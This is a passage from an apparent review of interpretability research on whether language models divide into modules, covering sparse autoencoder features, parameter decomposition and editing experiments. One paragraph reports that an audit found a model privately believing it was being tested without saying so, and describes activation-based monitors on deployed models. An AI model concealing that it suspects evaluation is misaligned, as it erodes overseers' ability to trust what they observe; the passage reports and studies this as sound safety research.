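All these searches are affected by problems with the features they start from. One is feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder replaces one feature with several more specific ones. A feature for mathematics might become one for algebra and another for geometry. The number of features therefore depends on the autoencoder's size, and researchers who choose different sizes get different graphs. Features can also be broken into simpler ones. Li and colleagues cite work by Bussmann and others that did this by training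 another autoencoder on the learned features. Leask and colleagues (2025) concluded that sparse autoencoders do not find a canonical set of units.

One defence of the approach is that groups may be more stable than the features in them. Features for algebra and geometry, for example, would probably both stay in the lobe for code and mathematics. Deng and colleagues also found that groups worked better than single features. When they used only the most influential feature for each concept or relation, the success rates on country facts fell from 96, 93 and 90 per cent to 83, 83 and 75 per cent. Li and colleagues compare the choice of scale to neuroscience, where researchers can study neurons, groups of neurons or whole regions without knowing in advance which will be most useful.

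This reply works only if features split within a module. Suppose a model uses one mechanism to add numbers in both recipes and invoices. A large autoencoder might have separate features for "adding in a recipe" and "adding in an invoice", and clustering would put them in different groups. The network would then look more modular than it is, because both features depend on the same mechanism. Anyone who claims to have found modules should therefore check that the same modules appear with autoencoders of different sizes and with different random starting weights.

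Another objection is that features leave much of the network's activity unexplained. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction reduced a language model's performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying circuits requires replacing activations at several layers, which may reduce performance further. The unexplained activity matters for modularity because it could contain the connections between apparent modules. In the recurrent networks that Saha and colleagues studied, the residual block mattered to both tasks.

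Leo Gao, who also works on autoencoders, broadly agreed with this way of measuring the error, but proposed also judging features by how well one can explain when they are active. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the conversion into computing power is hard to do reliably, and that autoencoders could be useful despite their errors. That is a reasonable defence of using them to find particular features, but it does not much support a claim about how a whole network divides, since such a claim has to account for most of what the network does.

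Features that people can interpret may not reflect what a network has learned. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common tests. Interventions partly answer this objection, because swapping China for Nigeria changes the model's answers in the predicted way. The lobes have no support from interventions. Li and colleagues compared them with shuffled labels and random directions, but a comparison with an untrained network would better show how much of the grouping comes from the text alone.

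Some researchers now doubt that learned features are needed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", each picking out some of the times a particular neuron is active.

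### Where the work on features stands

Researchers can now list millions of features, trace how they produce an answer to one prompt, and use groups of them to change a model's answers. But they do not have a graph of a whole language model that separates useful links from interference, so they have not been able to test whether the model's features form modules.

Two of the largest teams have also moved away from trying to describe whole models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). The Anthropic team had long aimed to break models into interpretable components and explain how they interact. It now prioritises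 work that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for unexpressed bad intentions and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

Lindsey gives practical reasons for much of the change. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and recent incidents have required investigation. The team also found it hard to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms. As a result, fewer people will be building the graphs needed to look for modules in language models, though none of these reasons is evidence that the modules don't exist.

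Anthropic has had more success with translating activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind as the basis of monitors on its deployed models, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. They can help people find out what a model is representing at a given moment without first dividing it into parts, but for that reason they cannot show whether the mechanisms behind its goals are separate from the rest.

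## Looking for modules among parts of the weights

Features describe what a network represents, but its weights do the computing, so researchers have also tried to divide up the weights. Csordás and colleagues looked for the individual weights that each function needs. This fails if a rotation or superposition spreads two functions over the same weights. Parameter decomposition instead writes the weights as a sum of simple matrices, each of which may involve every weight in a layer. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes all the matrices of a small language model this way, except those that turn tokens into activations and back.

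### Components that read and write

The method writes each weight matrix W as

W = Σ꜀ u꜀v꜀ᵀ + Δ

Each term u꜀v꜀ᵀ is a weight component, a rank-one matrix. It measures how far the incoming activations point along v꜀ and adds a proportional amount of u꜀ to the output. Δ is the difference between W and the sum of the components. There can be more components than W has rows or columns, so the method allows for superposition, which the local interaction basis did not.

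In the toy model's pentagon, for example, the matrix that packs five features into two dimensions has rank 2. Singular value decomposition splits it into two pieces that each mix several features, and almost every input uses both. Parameter decomposition can split it into five components, each of which reads one feature and writes that feature's direction, so an input with one feature needs only one component. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) shows that the method finds these five components in a toy network of this kind. In the network's middle step, which copies the packed features unchanged, the method finds two components that are always in use, because all five features pass through the same two dimensions.

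To decide which components an input needs, the researchers train a second network that gives each component an importance between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. A component with an importance of 1 has to stay, but wholly or partly removing one with an importance of 0 should leave the output unchanged.

### Removing parts in any combination

Removing all the unimportant components at once and checking the output is not enough, because components can pass this check without revealing anything about how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues give a counterexample in which someone invents a separate component for every training text, chosen to reproduce the model's output on that text by itself. These components are only a lookup table, yet they pass the check. They fail if some of the unimportant components stay on, because those add their own outputs to the correct one.

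The method therefore multiplies each component by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where g is its importance and r can be any number from 0 to 1. A component with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, and one with g = 0 can have any strength. Ideally, the output stays the same for every choice of r for every component. This is a strict form of separability. If two components cancel each other, for instance, removing both changes nothing but removing one does, so both count as important.

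### Three versions and five penalties

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, published in early 2025, introduced the idea of splitting a network into sparsely used parts that add up to its weights. Each part was a full set of weights for the whole network, so a thousand parts took as much memory as a thousand copies of it. Later that year, stochastic parameter decomposition switched to rank-one components and chose the values of r at random. Both papers dealt mainly with toy models. In language models, random choices missed some very harmful combinations, so the 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition, adds an optimiser that searches for them. It minimises a weighted sum of five penalties:

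| Penalty | What it measures | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| adversarial reconstruction | change in the output when an optimiser picks harmful values of r | separability in bad cases |
| random reconstruction | change in the output when chance picks r | separability on average |
| importance | total importance of all components | sparse use |
| frequency | importance again, with a higher rate for components in frequent use | simple components |
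| remainder | size of Δ | components that add up to the original weights |

The first two penalties measure the change in output as a KL divergence. The divergence is 0 if the altered model gives every next token the same probability as the original, and it grows as the probabilities differ more.

An adversary with complete freedom would make even good decompositions fail. In the hand-built networks that run many circuits on shared neurons, each inactive circuit adds a little noise, and most of it cancels out. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add either 0.001 or −0.001 at random. Their total is typically about 0.1 in size, but an adversary that removes all the negative contributions leaves a total of about 5. To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts when they evaluate a decomposition.

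### A four-layer language model

The team took apart a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large collection of text and code. They allowed up to 38,912 components for its 24 weight matrices. After training, 9,972 components were alive, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. At each position in a text, the model needed an average of 205 of these, or about 2 per cent.

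The researchers then compared the model's loss with and without the unimportant components. To put the differences in perspective, they noted how much of its training compute the original model had used to reach the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Training compute needed for this loss |
|---|---|---|
| original | 2.71 | 100% |
| all components at full strength, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
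| unimportant components weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| components with importance 0 removed | 2.94 | 12% |
| components with importance up to 0.5 removed | 3.02 | 8% |

The components together account for nearly everything the model does. The evidence for sparse use is weaker, since keeping only the important components gives a model about as good as the original was after an eighth of its training. Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder left it about as good as it was after 10 per cent of its training, though such figures are hard to compare between models. The count of 205 is little evidence by itself, because a penalty pushes it down, as with autoencoders. But a model with so few active parts still writes recognisable text.

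The results on separability depend on whether components are weakened at random or by an adversary. Random weakening raises the loss by only 0.13. When an adversary searches for harmful values of r, the divergence from the original model is 0.83 after 20 steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. The adversary can change only components that are supposed not to matter, yet after 160 steps the model does worse than if it gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability, which would produce a divergence of at most 10.8.

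Some of this damage may come from the harmless kind of noise described above. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a better decomposition would resist the adversary for longer, but they aren't sure how much resistance it needs. They suggest it should at least survive the removals people would actually want to make. That standard is sensible for studying or editing a model, but it may be too weak for the plan of freezing a system's goals and retraining the rest. Retraining is an optimisation, like the adversary's search, and can find combinations of changes that are unlikely to arise by chance.

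The number of live components also helps indicate how many circuits share a model's neurons. This model has 9,972 live components, including those in attention, which is fewer than its 12,288 neurons outside the attention heads. The average matrix has about 416 live components and could have a rank of up to 768. Some matrices may have more live components than their rank, but the total fits Bushnaq's earlier impression that GPT-2 small rarely has more independent pieces than neurons in a layer. If the count is right, this model is far from having so many circuits that those sharing neurons break down.

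### How many components one prediction needs

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.59. To see how, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that still produced this prediction. When they simply removed everything outside the set, six components were enough. One group of four carried the information that a princess is female from one word to the next, and the other two responded to the verb and favoured a pronoun. With only these six, the probability of "her" rose to 0.90.

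The six components are not the whole mechanism, however. When an adversary could choose which of the other components to leave on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 components held up much better against the adversary. The six raise the probability of "her", but they don't suppress the parts of the model that favor other words. Many methods for finding circuits test a circuit only by removing everything else, so the circuits they find may look smaller and more separate than they are.

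The corresponding set for "The prince lost" had 160 components, and 95 of the 150 from the first sentence reappeared in the same positions. The sentences differ in only one word, so it is not surprising that they share most of their mechanism. The components that carried "female" did not reappear.

### Removing and rewriting components

If a component implements one mechanism, changing it should change one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a component in the third layer that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write direction with one that makes the letter "o" more likely, to make the model turn emoticons into surprised faces. This worked with limited effects on other text, but a standard fine-tuning method trained on 947 examples achieved the same with fewer side effects. The team also calls the example cherry-picked,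 because they chose a behaviour that seemed to have a few components dedicated to it.

Vigouroux and Sharkey made more precise edits with a method that needs less compute and decomposes only the mechanisms for chosen inputs. It trains on both the chosen inputs and ordinary text. On the chosen inputs, an adversary can remove Δ, so the components must account for the model's computation without it. On ordinary text, Δ always stays on and can hold all the other mechanisms. Training on the chosen inputs alone would leave the components arbitrary in any direction those inputs never use, and removing such components did heavy damage on other inputs.

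The researchers tried this on a twelve-layer model with two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The method returned 248 components. Removing some of them affected only the first line, and removing others affected only the second, which is a double dissociation between two memorised phrases. The researchers could erase the model's completion of either line with almost no change to other text. They also exchanged the write directions of two pairs of components, and the model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". The training did not reward components for working after such an exchange, so this is good evidence that they correspond to something in the model. This is an easy case, though, because both phrases are short and fixed.

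A broader test used CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The method found 1,638 components that process CSS in the four-layer model. A model with only these components stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but failed on other languages, with divergences of 2 or more. The researchers could not remove all 1,638 to erase CSS, because many of them also process other text. They found a smaller set that rarely does, including one component that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing these one at a time made the model worse at CSS without affecting its performance on the other languages. The model's ability to write CSS seems to combine some mechanisms specific to CSS with many shared ones. Features in Gemma 2 2B showed a similar pattern, in that groups for particular topics could be removed but the model also depended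 on frequently used features.

The method can also miss a mechanism when another does the same job, because the importance penalty favours marking one of the two as unimportant. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small network that learned to copy a number twice, once in each of two attention layers, and their decomposition missed many of the duplicate parts. They found some sign of this problem in the CSS test but none in the numpy and pandas test. An engineer who used such a decomposition to freeze a mechanism might leave a second copy free to change.

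### Components that cross attention heads

Attention heads are natural candidates for modules because a transformer's design gives each head its own weights. But in the four-layer model, the components of the attention matrices usually spread over several of the six heads in a layer. One pair of components in the second layer makes the model attend to recent words. The first component helps decide which positions to look for and the second which positions to find, and both are important at nearly every position. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the first component, attention to recent words fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other component of the same matrix had no noticeable effect on this behaviour.

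The spread of weights across heads is weak evidence by itself, because the method lets components span heads by default. The removal test is stronger evidence, and it suggests that heads, like neurons, can be the wrong place to look for modules. Other components are more local, such as one that responds to phrases like "it is" and "there is" and lies mainly in two heads.

### Two circuits in one component

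A rank-one matrix can hold more than one circuit. If circuits A and B read different directions and both write to u, their weights add up to

uv_Aᵀ + uv_Bᵀ = u(v_A + v_B)ᵀ

which is again a single rank-one matrix. The same happens if they read the same direction and write to different ones. Circuits that share neurons are especially prone to this. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a ping pong construction with 64 circuits in layers of 21 neurons, where groups of eight circuits start from or end at the same neurons. Eight components can then stand in for all 64. Since only one circuit runs at a time, exactly one component is important either way, and the importance penalty gives no reason to separate them.

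The frequency penalty is meant to supply that reason. For a component that is fully important at s positions, it is proportional to s log₂(1 + s). For one component used at 500 positions, this expression is 500 × log₂501, or about 4,480. For two components used at 250 positions each, the total is about 3,990, so splitting lowers the penalty. The team still saw signs of merging in some decompositions, usually as a component that did one job when its input was positive and an unrelated job when it was negative. In the princess example, one component responds to women's names and also to some scientific writing.

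Merging makes a network look less modular than it is, because two jobs appear to depend on the same mechanism. It also lowers the component count, which weakens the comparison with the number of neurons. Narrow data make merging a bigger problem. For the numpy and pandas prompts in the four-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey found 77 live components, while the full decomposition uses at least 1,708. This is partly because components that always act together on those prompts can merge into one.

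### Whether mechanisms add up

All these methods assume that a network's weights are a sum with one term for each mechanism. Shi and colleagues report that Olah and others (2025) doubt this. A single neuron can show how the assumption might fail. Suppose it computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1), where each input is 0 or 1. The neuron computes the AND of x₁ and x₂ when x₃ and x₄ are off, and the AND of x₃ and x₄ when x₁ and x₂ are off. The four weights can be divided between the two ANDs, but each AND needs the whole bias of −1. With only half of it, the first AND would return 0.5 instead of 0 when only x₁ is on.

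Making the bias a third part that both ANDs use repairs the sum. But then neither AND is a single part, and removing the third part breaks both. The four-layer model has at least one such shared component. It acts much like a bias in the last attention layer, has strong links to many later components, and is essential for predicting closing brackets, apparently because it sets the typical size of activations. A few shared parts would do little to undermine the idea of separate mechanisms. But if most mechanisms depended on many of them, an additive decomposition would identify the parts correctly and still give a poor picture of how they group by function.

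### Tying components to features

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) combined parameter decomposition with a sparse autoencoder. Each weight component is switched on and off by one of the autoencoder's features, and the active components are trained to reproduce the output of their matrix. This avoids tracing every change through the rest of the model, so the method works on larger models. The researchers applied it to one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with about eight billion parameters.

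They measured how often a language model could pick out the one example that did not belong to a component. On a matrix from Gemma 2 2B, the model succeeded 62 per cent of the time with components from the new method and 20 per cent with those from adversarial decomposition, which is no better than chance. The comparison may understate how well adversarial decomposition works, because it was run with 36,864 components for one matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues used at most 3,584 and advise against allowing many more than the matrix needs.

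The new method drops the requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination, which was the most useful part of the old method for studying modularity. Cao and colleagues dropped it because it had mixed or negative effects on their results. They also fixed the average number of active components at 32. Sparse use is therefore a setting in their method, and training does not reward separability. The components also inherit the autoencoder's choice of features and its problems, such as feature splitting.

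### Whether the method assumes modularity

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that any one input leaves some of a typical network's mechanisms unused, or at least less used than others. They argue that a network without this property could not be called modular. Citing their work as proof of this assumption would be circular. However, they assume sparse use, not modularity in the fuller sense, and several of their results could have counted against it or against separability.

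If every output had depended on most of the weights, no decomposition could have kept the loss near 2.94 using 2 per cent of its live components. The adversarial test gave mixed results.

When the team varied the number of available components eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count from the one above. In transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. If the method imposed its own divisions on the network, it would probably find more components whenever more were available, so the result suggests that the number of parts comes from the network.

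Repeating the decomposition from different random starting points produced different sets of parts, although the runs agreed far more than chance would predict. When the team matched each component with its closest counterpart in another run, the read directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 and the write directions 0.48. Untrained components scored about 0.13, and transcoders with their usual training scored 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a division into modules would be convincing only if it appeared in most of them.

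A useful control would be to decompose a network with random weights and see how few components the method needs when training has built no mechanisms.

None of these tests could have shown that a network's mechanisms are not grouped into larger modules, because a network made of 10,000 removable mechanisms with no larger divisions among them would pass them all.

### Whether the components form groups

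A mechanism may need components from several matrices, so Bushnaq and colleagues also developed a way to cluster them. It looks for the grouping that gives the shortest description of which components the model uses, by minimising

Σᵢ sᵢ(log₂k + αrᵢ)

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is how often group i is in use, rᵢ is the number of components in it, and α sets the cost of large groups. Merging two components saves having to name both when they occur together, but it brings in an unneeded component when only one occurs. For two equally common components, merging pays if α is below

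c/(1 − c) × (log₂k)/2

where c is the chance that one is in use when the other is. With 10,000 groups, this threshold is about 60 for components that coincide 90 per cent of the time and about 6.6 for those that coincide half the time.

The team rarely used the groups, because single components were already easy to interpret, and they did not tune α carefully. The procedure compares components only at the same position in the text, so it cannot group parts of a mechanism that work on different words. More importantly, it groups components that occur together, whether or not they interact. The lobes of features in Gemma 2 2B had the same weakness.

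The only evidence about interaction is a preliminary measurement on the first matrix of each MLP. For each pair of components, the researchers multiplied how much the components write to the same neurons by how often both are important with large activations at the same position. In the first layer, most pairs scored far lower than a component paired with itself. Many of the high scores were between components in the same group, and many others involved a few components that interact with almost every other component. The second layer had many more high scores, which the researchers took as a possible sign that that layer's decomposition had gone wrong.

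We would expect this pattern from modules with some shared machinery, but part of it follows from the method. The score rises when two components are often used together, and the clustering had already grouped such components. High scores within groups are therefore likely even if the components have no special tendency to share neurons. Comparing neuron overlap alone, within and between groups, would be more informative.

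Bushnaq and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect unrelated circuits to interact little. If a circuit that recalls which city the Eiffel Tower is in interacted with one that counts months, each would cause errors in the other, so training should keep them apart. This is plausible for unrelated circuits, but it does not establish how many of a network's mechanisms are unrelated, or whether they form a few large modules or thousands of small ones.

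A direct test now looks feasible for small models. The team has a formula for how strongly each component influences each later one, averaged over the training data. With about 10,000 live components, there are at most 50 million pairs, about a millionth as many as for ten million features. One could find the division of this influence graph with the highest Q, compare that Q with the highest Q after shuffling the graph's links, and check whether the same groups reappear in decompositions from other starting points. The influence estimates rely on small changes and can understate some effects of attention, so one would then also need to test the effect of removing whole groups.
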